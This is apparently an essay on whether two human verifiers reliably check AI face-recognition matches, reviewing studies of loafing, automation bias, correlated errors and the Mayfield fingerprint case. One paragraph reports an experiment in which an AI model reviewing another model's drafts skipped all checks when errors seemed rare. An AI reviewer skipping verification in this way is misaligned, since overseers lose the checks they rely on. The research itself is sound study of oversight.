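Testing a verifier takes many cases. If a verifier catches all of n planted false matches, we can be 95% confident that they miss no more than about 3/n of such cases. Thirty tests without a mistake rule out a miss rate above roughly 10%, and it takes 300 to rule out one above 1%. Dutch experts handled 1,033 suitable domestic images in 2023, so 300 tests per expert would be excessive, but the police could pool results for the whole team. The planted matches must also be as hard to tell apart as real lookalikes, and someone has to remove them before they reach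 a detective.

The rule for disagreements determines whether doubt counts for or against the person in the photograph. The Dutch rule counts it in the person's favour, so the police lose some true matches. Calling in a third expert to break ties would recover some of those but let through more false matches. Letting the two experts discuss the case might bring out a detail that one of them missed, or the junior expert might simply defer to the senior one. If they do discuss it, they should record their separate verdicts first so that the disagreement rate can still be measured.

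A verifier with the authority to reject a match can still give in to an impatient detective. The Dutch arrangement makes it harder for outsiders to pressure an expert, because the comparing experts don't know which case they are working on and the detective presumably doesn't know who rejected the match. Managers can still use the stored forms to trace a careless verdict to the person who gave it.

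Giving the two verifiers different roles may be the most useful choice for cases like Woodruff's. Facts about a case can bias a face comparison, which is a reason to hide them from the experts. But such facts, like a pregnancy or a home 300 miles away, would also have cleared the innocent suspects in Detroit and Florida. A force could have experts compare the faces without knowing the facts of the case, then ask someone who does know them to look for reasons why the suspect could not be the culprit.

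When one person compares the faces and another investigates the suspect, neither checks the other's work, so a mistake by the face examiner would go uncorrected. The AI Act would probably not accept this division by itself, since both of its verifiers must confirm the identification. Where the rule applies, a police force would need two people to compare the faces and a third to investigate the suspect.

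## Does each verifier try less hard?

Police records can show who signed off on a face match, but not how hard each person looked or would have looked alone. Laboratory experiments can come closer to measuring this, because researchers plant the errors and decide at random who gets a partner. In most of these experiments, participants err by overlooking a fault, such as a crack or a wrong reading. Confirming a false match is a similar mistake, since the verifier overlooks a difference between two faces.

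Research on loafing began with physical work. Bertović (2016) recounts in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* that in Max Ringelmann's rope-pulling experiments, people pulled about 7% below their potential in pairs and 51% below it in groups of eight. Some of that loss may have been poor coordination, but later researchers also found a drop among people who wrongly believed that others were pulling with them. Performance also drops when people keep watch in groups. In an experiment cited by Skitka, people made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen in groups of three as they did alone.

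### Two people watching the same machine

In a study for NASA in the 1990s, Skitka and her colleagues tested whether a second person helps when a machine gives bad advice. They gave 144 students the flight task with the fallible computer aid described earlier, with 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, and the students could have caught all twelve errors by checking their gauges and map.

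On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either number. Displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction didn't help, and neither did telling students beforehand that they must check. Students whose training explained how people come to rely too much on automated aids followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but they missed about as many events.

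If each student follows 54% of the wrong instructions, and either member of a pair can stop the other, a pair whose members judge independently should follow only 29%, or fewer than two of the six. A comparison of 48 crews with 48 individuals would very probably have revealed an improvement that large, but could easily have missed one of half an instruction.

The set-up also gave the second person little chance to help. Only the pilot pressed buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed a wrong instruction had to speak up in time. The co-pilot also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work. A verifier under the AI Act has more power, because nothing can happen without their confirmation. The researchers counted errors, not checks, so they could not tell whether anyone had tried less hard. The journal version, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), is one of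 the studies that later researchers cite most often against the idea that crews do better. A companion study at NASA with professional pilots used only two-person crews, so it cannot by itself show what the second pilot added.

In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013), Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin, later measured how much people checked an automated process. They had 46 people run a simulated control room, where monitoring the process was one of three simultaneous tasks. Those who believed a crewmate was monitoring the same process checked it less than those working alone and were more likely to miss a surprise failure. The loss was smaller among people who also had a crewmate but expected the researchers to track each person's performance and report it back to them.

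This established that people try less hard, but not whether two people still do better than one. Cymek and colleagues tested that in 2016 with 36 participants, nearly all of them students. A machine reported the state of a chemical reaction, for example "temperature high", and proposed what to do. Participants had to click on two readings to check a report fully, and they also had to do mental arithmetic and operate valves in a cooling system. There were 144 reports in 48 minutes. Some participants worked alone, while others met a partner at the start, sat behind a partition, and knew that only the pair's joint result would count.

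People working alone fully checked 112 reports on average, and people with a partner checked 85. At least one member of the pair checked 125. Had both partners worked as hard as the people on their own, and independently, they would have covered about

144 × (1 − (1 − 112/144)²) ≈ 137.

The second person therefore added 13 checks instead of 25, and loafing removed about half of the pair's potential gain. By the earlier break-even calculation, each partner had to check more than 53% of the reports for the pair to do better than one person alone, and they checked 59%.

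Cymek and her colleagues drew a harsher conclusion, that loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a second person. Their reason was that the difference between 112 and 125 was not statistically significant (p = 0.18), meaning that chance could easily have produced it. With so few participants, this is weak evidence that the gain was zero. The published test result implies a 95% range for the pairs' advantage from about six fewer checks to 31 more. That range includes zero, but also the 25 extra checks that a pair would have made without loafing. The test also appears to count each pair twice, once for each member. If so, the true range is even wider.

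Most of the pairs' lead disappeared over the 48 minutes, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to use pairs every day. The pairs were clearly ahead for about the first eight minutes, but then the people working alone got better at fitting in the checks and those with partners slackened a little. The machine never made a mistake during the experiment, though, so nobody had a reason to regret skipping a check.

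### Expecting feedback

Cymek next gave participants real failures to find. In the two experiments of *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people again worked alone or with a partner, but some of those with partners expected to learn afterwards how well they had done individually. People with partners who didn't expect this feedback found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. Those who expected it checked and found about as much as people working alone, and as pairs they did better than one person.

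This is some of the best evidence that having a partner does not by itself explain the reduced effort. Both groups had partners, but they differed in whether anyone would learn what each person had done. The result fits the theory that people loaf when nobody can tell their work apart from a colleague's. Participants had not yet received any feedback, so the promise of it was enough for one session, but it might not be enough for a year in which the feedback never came.

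The poor result for pairs without feedback probably also depended on the task. If partners miss failures independently and each catches 25% fewer than they would alone, the pair does no better than a lone worker only when the lone worker would find about 89% of the failures or more. If a lone worker would find half, the pair should still find 61% despite the same drop.

Making people feel judged may worsen their decisions. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment on how worrying about one's image affects the use of AI advice. The affected participants followed the advice 4.5 percentage points less often and did worse as a result. They replaced recommendations that were right 85% of the time with their own answers, which were right only about 25% of the time, and there was no sign that they tried harder. A verifier who wants to look independent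 could likewise reject true matches without comparing the faces more carefully. Feedback should therefore cover true matches that verifiers reject as well as false matches that they accept.

### One person after another

In the control-room experiments, both people watched at the same time. With payments and face matches, the two people more often check one after the other, and the second may know what the first decided.

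Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, studied this with a routine error-checking task. As Bertović describes it, participants looked for 12 errors in a transcript, working alone, before another checker or after one. The other checker could be a fellow student, a faculty member or a computer. Participants who believed they were on a team made more errors than those working alone, especially if they thought the other checker was reliable. They loafed less when the researchers could identify their work.

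Bertović studied this question with people who had some training in inspecting materials, most of them trainees and the rest researchers or instructors. They had to find and measure 37 flaws across 20 ultrasonic images of copper canisters designed to hold spent nuclear fuel.

In her first experiment, 29 trainees and researchers did the task twice, once alone and once believing that a colleague would check their work afterwards. They did equally well both times. In each condition they missed only about one flaw on average and measured five or six wrongly. Because they missed so few, there was little room for a difference in how many they found. Doing the same task twice within a couple of hours may also have encouraged them to do it the same way.

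In the second experiment, 55 people checked reports supposedly written by another inspector. Bertović told some of them that this inspector was highly experienced, expecting them to check less carefully, but they didn't. She had meant to plant nine errors in the reports and later discovered that there were 13. With about a third of the entries in doubt, the checkers soon saw that the inspector was not very good, even if they had been told he was experienced. They found most of the missing flaws and removed most of the false ones, but their final reports contained as many measuring errors as before. The experiment did not compare them with people working alone, because the task required a report written by someone else.

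The result may reflect social compensation, the opposite of loafing, in which people sometimes work harder to make up for a weak colleague. In another experiment that Bertović recounts, participants whom Marold told that their partner might be slacking put in more effort than those with a supposedly motivated partner. The danger for a two-person rule is therefore greatest when the first person is good. A second verifier who rarely sees a mistake has much less reason to stay alert than one who often sees obvious mistakes.

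Cymek and Dietrich Manzey tested this more directly in two experiments published in 2022. Participants again handled three tasks in a simulated chemical plant, including checking product quality, either alone or as one of two successive checkers. Cymek (2024) summarises the results in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. Neither checker loafed when the second could not see the first one's verdicts. When the second checkers could see them, and the verdicts were nearly always right, they checked much less and missed more defects. They did not use the time they saved to do better on their other tasks. The first checkers, who knew that a colleague would see their work, kept up their effort. In both experiments, the pair still found more defects than one person.

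Cymek's 2024 experiments repeated the comparison without the competing tasks. Participants searched 320 grey, noisy images, made to resemble mammograms, for a letter E hidden in one image in ten. The images were blurred except in a small square under the mouse, which let the computer record how much of each image a person examined and for how long. In the first experiment, the second inspectors did not see their partner's marks. In the second, they saw marks that they believed came from their partner. These marks were complete and correct for three quarters of the session and then stopped, leaving nine letters for the second inspectors to find themselves.

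| Letters found, out of nine | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second inspector blind (average over the session) | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Second inspector sees marks (last quarter only) | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |

Cymek found no measurable loafing in the blind experiment. Together, the two inspectors found 71% of the letters, slightly more than the 64% expected from two people working independently and performing as well as those working alone. When the marks were visible, first inspectors spent 8.9 seconds on each image and second inspectors spent 7.0. Neither group differed significantly from people working alone, who spent 7.6 seconds. The first inspectors may have tried a little harder because a colleague would see their work, and the second inspectors a little less hard.

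Each group had only about 20 people, so the experiments could reliably detect only large differences and may have missed a modest amount of loafing. The pair scores in the second experiment are also partly artificial, because Cymek combined the results of real first inspectors with those of second inspectors who had seen a flawless script. In a real pair, the second inspector would have seen marks on fewer than half of the letters and might have worked harder in response.

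The pairs in these experiments did so well partly because the task was hard. People working alone found only 40% of the letters in the blind experiment, so a pair would still have found more even if each member had found little more than half as many as someone working alone. Cymek suspects that second checkers slackened so much more in the chemical plant because of the workload, but this is a guess, because she didn't compare the same task with and without the distractions. If she is right, an officer who confirms matches in between phone calls is more likely to loaf than an examiner who does nothing else.

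Pairs detected more but also raised more false alarms, as usually happens when either inspector can raise one. In the blind experiment, pairs wrongly marked something three times per 320 images, compared with 1.6 times for one person.

### When the first checker is a machine

In a face search, software proposes the match, so the first officer may already be in the position of a second checker who can see a reliable colleague's verdict. In the chemical plant, people reduced their effort most in that position.

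Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested something close to this by having 42 students search pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. About half worked alone. The others received boards on which a robot arm called Panda had supposedly already marked the defects. These students had watched the arm move over a tray of boards and could hear it working behind a partition, though it did not actually inspect them. Every defect was marked on the first 240 boards, but five were left unmarked on the last 80.

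Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and students working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups uncovered nearly all of each board, spent about the same time on it, and said that they had worked hard and felt responsible for the result. The researchers suspect that the students with the robot were looking at the boards without taking in what they saw. If they are right, a log showing that an officer spent 40 seconds on each match would be weak evidence of careful checking.

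The evidence is weaker than it looks. The difference is significant only on a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that the robot made people more careful. The difference could also arise because people are worse at finding things they rarely find. The students working alone had found dozens of defects by the time they reached the last 80 boards, while those working with Panda had gone through 240 boards without coming across an unmarked defect. The students working with Panda may have lost the habit of finding defects, or never acquired it, without relying on Panda as a colleague.

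An experiment with AI reviewers separates the effect of rare errors from the effect of shared work more cleanly, although it isn't direct evidence about people. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), the AI model Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked drafts by another AI model after learning how often such drafts contained errors. It had no colleague to share the checking with. Nine lookups were enough to check every line. In 96% of 120 reviews, the model made either all nine or none, and it switched from none to nine at an error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%. In a related test, it corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up the line that exposed it, so it missed errors only when it didn't look.

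A good first check leaves fewer errors for the second verifier to find. That rarity could also make people less careful, even if they aren't relying on someone else to do the work. Individual feedback addresses loafing, but a verifier who sees one false match in 500 may need planted false matches to stay in practice, however responsible he feels.

Skitka's first study for NASA suggests that a machine alone can have a large effect. Half of the 80 students had a computer aid, and both groups faced the same six events that the aid failed to announce. Students with the aid missed 41% of these events, compared with 3% for students without it. Those who agreed most strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made the most errors. The aid still raised the average score over all 100 events from 84 to 89, because it was usually right. An organisation could therefore be right to use the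 software and still have a serious problem in the cases where the software is wrong.

Newer research is mixed on whether people treat AI as a colleague. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) cites studies in which people reduced their effort when an AI system made confident predictions. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in German breast screening spent less time on scans the software had tagged as normal, which may have been sensible. But in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people who considered a moral failure by their team assigned themselves more responsibility when their partner was an AI system than when it was a person, with average ratings of 47.8 and 40.8. This makes it less likely that people leave moral responsibility to the AI, but it doesn't show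 that they check its work, and the students who worked after the robot also felt responsible.

The control-room experiments are the most relevant to the AI Act's arrangement of two people and one machine. In the 2016 experiment, participants who worked "alone" were still checking a machine, and they skipped 22% of its reports. Those who also had a human partner skipped 41%. A second person can therefore weaken a check that the machine has already weakened. But the partners worked at the same time and expected no individual feedback, and the later blind experiments give some reason to think that a police force could avoid much of this loss.

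### What would settle it for trained staff

Most participants were students, and none of these experiments lasted longer than a couple of hours. Linda Onnasch, one of the researchers behind the robot study, said that motivation tends to drop much more in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback (Brewer Gillham, 2023, *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*), but her study did not measure this. Cymek said the next step was to test skilled workers in their real workplaces.

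Laboratory studies may well understate loafing, because participants know they are being studied. Bertović mentions experienced inspectors who took hours over an area they would normally have finished far sooner, because they feared their superiors would see the results. They returned to their usual pace once the researchers promised them anonymity. But laboratory studies could also overstate loafing, because trained professionals may take more pride in the work than students earning course credits, and they have more to lose from a scandal.

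A convincing field trial would randomly assign trained staff to work alone, in pairs with a blind second check, or in pairs where the second person sees the first verdict. In each arrangement, only some staff would receive regular reports on their own mistakes. The organisation would plant known errors and count how many each person caught and how many each pair missed. The trial would have to run for at least six months so that researchers could compare the first few weeks, when everybody is being especially careful, with later ones.

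The main obstacle is the number of cases. Suppose that people working alone catch 80% of planted errors and that loafing lowers this to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, the researchers would need about 290 planted errors in each group, and more in practice because some people are consistently better than others. If they planted one error in every 200 cases, to keep errors realistically rare, each group would have to process about 58,000 cases. A large bank could do that with payments, but the Dutch police had only 1,033 suitable images from their own investigations in 2023. They would have to join with other forces or plant errors much more often, and frequent errors may keep verifiers more alert than rare ones would.

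Announcing the planted errors would spoil part of the trial, because staff who know that someone is counting their mistakes are in much the same position as the participants who expected feedback. The groups without feedback would have to agree in advance to have their work studied, without knowing when or how they would be tested. Staff representatives might reasonably want a promise that managers would never see individual scores from those groups.

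Banks could more easily test whether the first person relies on the checker. When a company raises the value above which a payment needs a checker, for example from $10,000 to $20,000, its clerks become solely responsible for payments between those amounts. If they then make fewer mistakes on those payments, while their error rate on larger ones stays the same, they were probably relying on the checker before.

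## Do two verifiers make the same mistakes?

Two verifiers who both work hard can still confirm the same false match. Suppose two officers compare a still from a shop's camera with a custody photograph. Both see the same blurred still, in which a cap hides the man's forehead, and the same candidate, whom the software picked out of a million people because he looks like the man in the still. If the screen shows a similarity score, both see that too. Putting the officers in separate rooms doesn't change what they see. Trying harder may not help much either, just as it may not have helped the three Citibank employees who shared a false belief about the Revlon payment.

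### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Errors are correlated when two verifiers tend to make them on the same cases. The correlation r is 0 if one verifier's mistakes have nothing to do with the other's, and 1 if they always make the same ones. If each verifier wrongly confirms a share e of false matches, the chance that both confirm the same one is

e² + r·e(1 − e).

The first term is the chance for two people whose mistakes are unrelated, and the second is the extra risk from mistakes they share. With an error rate of 10%, and the 900 false and 100 true matches from the earlier example, the results are:

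| Correlation | Chance that both err | False matches both confirm (of 900) | True matches lost (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 50 | 14.5 |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 82 | 11 |
| 1 | 10% | 90 | 10 |

The last column falls because officers who agree more often also block fewer true matches. If r is the same for true and false matches, correlation multiplies both the false matches the second officer catches and the true matches the officer wrongly blocks by 1 − r. Correlation therefore doesn't change whether catching the false matches is worth missing the true ones, but it can make the second officer not worth the salary, which stays the same however little the officer adds.

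A correlation can arise without any contact between the verifiers, simply because some cases are harder than others. Suppose that 100 of the 900 false matches are close lookalikes, which each officer confirms 74% of the time, and that each confirms only 2% of the other 800. Each officer still makes 90 mistakes in total. But both will confirm about 55 of the lookalikes and almost none of the rest, so 55 false matches get through instead of nine. The correlation in this case is 0.57. In general, for two people who judge separately,

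r = V / (e(1 − e)),

where V is the variance, from case to case, in the share of verifiers who would get the case wrong. Blind verification stops the second officer from copying the first, but it leaves V as it was.

### Four examiners and one fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag of detonators, and the FBI matched it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Agents arrested him on 6 May. The print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield went free two weeks later. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, covers the mistake.

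The review's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case* describes how examiner Terry Green searched FBI databases covering more than 47 million people. One search returned 20 candidates, with Mayfield fourth. Green decided that the print matched Mayfield's left index finger and, following the laboratory's usual practice, stopped comparing it with the other candidates.

A second examiner then had to verify the match. The unit chief, Michael Wieners, chose John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience, who confirmed the match three days after Green's decision. Wieners reviewed their results and agreed, without doing a full examination himself. Both men knew Green's conclusion, because FBI verifiers always knew the first examiner's conclusion before they started.

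Experts disagree about how much this mattered. The FBI convened an international panel of seven fingerprint specialists, who thought knowing Green's conclusion had "tainted" the later examinations. Wieners admitted that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased him. But in *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, the Inspector General found too little evidence to conclude that Massey was also biased. Massey had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding and didn't depend on Green for assignments or promotion. He declined to be interviewed and left no notes on his reasoning, so nobody could settle the question.

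The Inspector General put a lot of weight on a fourth examiner, Kenneth Moses. Mayfield's lawyers had picked him from a list of outside experts, and the court appointed him to review the print independently. On 19 May he testified that it was Mayfield's. Moses had no FBI colleagues to please, which suggests that office loyalty was not the main problem. But he knew the FBI's answer, which could still have influenced him. He later recalled the point at which "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

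The two men's fingerprints were also unusually alike. As many as ten features of the Madrid print matched both men's prints in position and direction, and Moses said he had never seen or read of two people sharing even eight. The Inspector General attributed the close resemblance to the computer search. A database of that size is likely to contain somebody whose print could pass for the real one if the image is poor, and the search is designed to rank that person near the top. Ken Smith, a member of the panel, had come across 25 to 30 wrong identifications in 14 years on a professional certification board, and all but one involved a candidate from a computer search. This suggests that such searches may make wrong identifications more likely, but he didn't say what share of correct identifications also came from them.

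Green also marked five features that Daoud's finger does not have. The Madrid print was blurred or ambiguous at those points, and he had apparently read the features into it after looking at Mayfield's print. An examiner who compares the same two prints side by side can easily make the same mistake, even if he doesn't know what a colleague decided.

Two other FBI examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences, but neither finished the comparison. The Spanish police issued a negative report on the match on 13 April, more than three weeks before the arrest. The doubters had no formal part in the FBI's decision. Under a rule like the AI Act's, the FBI could not have acted on the match if an examiner with doubts had been one of the two required verifiers.

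### What happens when fingerprint examiners work separately

The Mayfield case shows that several experts can make the same mistake, but not how often they do. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744 pairs. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger, and they took the non-matching pairs from difficult searches of the FBI's database, so the examiners faced the same sort of lookalikes that had fooled Green. On average, 23 examiners judged each pair, without learning what the others had decided.

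The examiners declared six false matches in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different people, and no two examiners made the same error. In one case, one of 30 examiners declared a match and 24 correctly ruled it out. A blind second examiner would very probably have caught each of these errors.

They wrongly ruled out true matches far more often, in 7.5% of comparisons, and 85% of the examiners did so at least once. Some of these mistakes overlapped. If prints that examiners considered too poor to compare are also counted, one examiner wrongly excluded 5.3% of the true pairs. Two would both exclude 0.3% if their errors were unrelated, but Ulery and colleagues estimated 0.85% from the data, which the formula converts to a correlation of about 0.11. A second examiner would repeat roughly one in six wrong exclusions and catch the other five.

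Six false matches are too few to show that shared false matches are rare. If 40% of false matches involved prints as deceptive as Mayfield's, a test that produced six false matches would still have about a 5% chance of including none of that kind. The examiners also knew they were taking a test, although their results were anonymous.

*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions* (2025) repeated the experiment with candidates from the FBI's current search system. The researchers worried that this system would produce more false matches because it is larger and can find closer lookalikes, but it apparently did not. The 156 examiners declared a match in 0.2% of their responses to prints from different people, and again no two made the same false match. One examiner made most of these errors, a problem that a second verifier can fix. Other examiners reproduced 15% of the wrong exclusions.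 If that is the chance that a second examiner repeats the first one's error, the correlation is again about 0.11.

These results make the FBI's old verification procedure look worse. Wieners told the Inspector General that he had never had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier since becoming unit chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. The Inspector General thought this might mean that the first examiners were careful, or that verification was a weak check.

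In 4.8% of decisions on true pairs in the 2011 test, the examiner did not declare a match even though most of the other examiners correctly did. Thousands of blind verifications should therefore have produced many cases in which the second examiner did not confirm the match. The test prints were harder than average, and a lower-ranking supervisor may have settled some disputes. Still, several years without a dispute suggests that the verifiers rarely judged the prints afresh.

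### Faces are harder

People are much worse at comparing unfamiliar faces than familiar ones. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), Australian passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers did no better than students, and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else.

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a police face search. They took real passport applications and had software pick the eight faces most similar to each applicant's from a database of more than a million. Half of the lists included an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or decide that the applicant wasn't there.

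| Group | People | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 48% |
| Passport staff who use such lists at work | 24 | 48% |
| Specialist face examiners | 7 | 69% |

The staff were no more accurate than people who had never done the job, and those with more years of service did no better. The specialists did better, mainly because they picked the wrong face less often, but there were only seven of them. Individual passport officers' accuracy ranged from 20% to 85%, so who the second verifier is probably matters more than how long they have worked there. The software was state of the art in 2015. Today's programs rank faces better, but the human task hasn't changed, and a better program searching a bigger database may offer even closer lookalikes.

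If each person gets half of the lists wrong, two people working independently will both be wrong on a quarter of them. The passport experiment's figures allow a rough estimate of the correlation between two people's errors. Accuracy varied across applicants with a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. About 20 people judged each applicant, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points. Removing that variance leaves a standard deviation of roughly 14 points for real differences in difficulty. That gives a correlation of about 0.08, which would make both people wrong on 27% of lists instead of 25%. The main problem in this experiment was therefore each person's high error rate rather than the overlap between their errors.

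The estimate has faults in both directions. It mixes lists that included the applicant with lists that did not, which probably makes the correlation look smaller than it would be for two people judging the same list. But it also counts both people as wrong even when they picked different faces, a disagreement that would stop the police from acting under a two-person rule.

Dowsett and Burton (2015) found that people matched faces more accurately when they worked in pairs. However, *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) reports that the better member's performance limited the pair's, or that the pair fell short of what two people with independent errors would achieve. The partners' errors may have overlapped, or the better member may sometimes have given way to the other. An overall gain in accuracy also doesn't show how many false matches a two-person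 rule would stop, because partners who discuss a face can settle on a joint answer instead of giving separate verdicts.

### What the software's verdict adds

Howard and colleagues also tested what happens when people see somebody else's answer. They showed 12 pairs of faces to 376 volunteers and analysed the responses of 343. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or from another person. The researchers swapped the labels between two versions of the test, so that each pair had one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the other half.

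| What volunteers saw | Different faces wrongly called the same | Same faces correctly called the same |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The label changed how much resemblance people required before calling two faces the same, but didn't measurably affect how well they could tell faces apart. Howard and colleagues therefore doubt an earlier explanation, that labels distract people from the faces. If they are right, telling an officer to look more carefully would not remove the bias. The volunteers trusted other people's ability to identify faces less than a computer's, but labels from either source shifted their judgments by the same amount. So an officer who sees a colleague's verdict may be no less biased than one who sees the software's.

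Suppose two officers make mistakes independently at these rates. Without labels, both would confirm about 32 of 900 false matches. If both saw "same person", they would confirm about 56. They would also confirm 52 of 100 true matches instead of 49. The officers confirm about 24 more false matches even though their mistakes are uncorrelated, because the label makes each of them more willing to confirm. The comparison is rough because the 19% and 25% rates come from different groups of volunteers, and the gap between them is less certain than the gap between the two labels.

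A similarity score can also make the officers' errors more correlated. Software tends to give its highest scores to the closest lookalikes, which are the false matches most likely to fool people even without a score. In the example with 100 lookalikes, if high scores raised each officer's error rate on them from 74% to 84%, the number that fooled both officers would rise from 55 to about 71.

The score also seems to influence people more when faces are harder to judge. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that people relied more on the algorithm when the faces were masked. A poor image may therefore cause shared mistakes in two ways, by hiding the differences between two faces and by making both officers rely more on the same score.

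The more recent *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (November 2024) also found that face recognition software could bias people. But it found that the software could help them notice the rare pair that does not match, which is a reason to show them its answer. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, an October 2025 experiment, found that people relied more on such software when they were short of time. It also cites earlier research in which participants followed on-screen labels even after researchers told them to ignore the labels. Telling people to disregard the software's score is therefore a poor substitute for removing it.

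### Hiding the score

Hiding the score from both officers until they have recorded their verdicts should reduce shared mistakes, and it takes little staff time. The software could then reveal the score and let either officer ask for another examination, while keeping the original verdicts in the log.

The objection to hiding the score is that it contains useful information. The best algorithms now match or outperform people at comparing unfamiliar faces, so officers who never see the score may reject true matches they would have accepted if they had seen it. In the calculation above, that loss was three true matches in 100.

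Police can use most of the information without showing it to anyone by setting a minimum score that a candidate must reach before going to the verifiers. Howard and colleagues mention a similar arrangement for forensic work, in which the examiner judges without knowing the algorithm's result and a third party combines the two. Unless the police also mixed in candidates that had failed, the officers would still know that every face they saw had passed the minimum, so some of the expectation would remain.

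Having one verifier judge before seeing the AI result is harder to arrange. Nobody can search a million photographs by eye, so in a face search the verifier has no candidate to compare until the software proposes one. But an officer can write down what the still shows, such as a scar or the shape of an ear, before opening the candidate's photograph. The international panel criticised Green for searching the database before he had fully analysed the Madrid print. If he had listed its features first, the five that he found only after seeing Mayfield's print would have stood out as late additions. Listing features first might take a few minutes per image, and it would help most with poor images, where people are more likely to see what they expect.

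Alternatively, the second officer could see all eight of the software's closest faces, in random order, without being told the first officer's choice. If both officers are wrong, they may then pick different people and expose the problem. At five minutes a face, though, checking the 180 confirmed matches from the earlier example would take 120 hours instead of 15. The police might also lose many true matches, since the specialists in the passport experiment misjudged 31% of such lists, though they were working in a hurry.

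None of these methods can fix an unclear image or a close resemblance between two people. When those cause the mistakes, a police force could look for a second image from another camera, or require a closer resemblance for people suggested by a computer search than for suspects whom detectives found by other means. It could also use tests of examiners' skills to pick verifiers with complementary strengths, as Ulery and colleagues suggest.

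### The missing measurement

None of these face experiments reports the correlation between the errors of two verifiers who separately judge the same AI match, which is the most important number for assessing a two-person rule. The estimates of 0.11 for fingerprints and 0.08 for faces are encouraging. At a correlation of 0.1, two officers who each err 10% of the time would let through 17 of the 900 false matches, compared with 90 for one officer. But the fingerprint figure comes from wrongly rejected matches, the face figure combines several kinds of mistake, and neither comes from people who were looking at a score. The correlation could be much higher for false matches that software has proposed and scored.

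A disagreement rate from existing records, such as the Dutch CATCH forms, would not be enough, because it doesn't reveal shared mistakes. A force would need to plant false matches chosen by its own software and show each of them to two officers separately. If c is the share of the first officer's errors that the second repeats, and both have the same error rate e, then

r = (c − e) / (1 − e).

With 900 such matches and an error rate of 10%, the first officers would make about 90 mistakes, enough to estimate c to within about ten percentage points. With 100 matches they would make about ten, too few for a useful estimate. If the force hid the score from a random half of the pairs, it would also learn how many of their shared mistakes came from seeing the score and how many from the faces themselves.

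## What hospital double checks show about routine use

Hospitals have used two-person rules with trained staff for decades, and researchers have counted the errors, which provides evidence that short laboratory experiments can't. On many wards, two nurses check a drug before a patient receives it. In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray).

### Two nurses and one dose

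Suppose a doctor orders 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram for a girl who weighs 12 kg. The syrup contains 24 mg per millilitre, so she needs 7.5 ml, but the nurse misreads her weight as 21 kg and draws up 13 ml. In an independent double check, the nursing version of blind verification, a second nurse reads the chart, independently calculates a dose of 7.5 ml and only then looks at the syringe. In a primed check, the first nurse says "13 ml of paracetamol for bed four", and the second sees 13 ml in the syringe and agrees.

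In 2016, seven trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a Sydney children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these doses. The nurses did an independent check for 36 of them, did a primed check for 3,296 (92.5%), and skipped all or part of the check for the other 231.

A reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's chart, without knowing which doses had been double-checked. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a second check and 71 per 100 without. The rates are high because the researchers counted any departure, except in timing, from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, and one dose could contain several errors. Most of the errors could have done little harm. The comparison is also imprecise because few doses went without a full check. After adjustment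 for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, the data were consistent with double checks reducing the odds of an error by as much as 35% or increasing them by as much as 21%.

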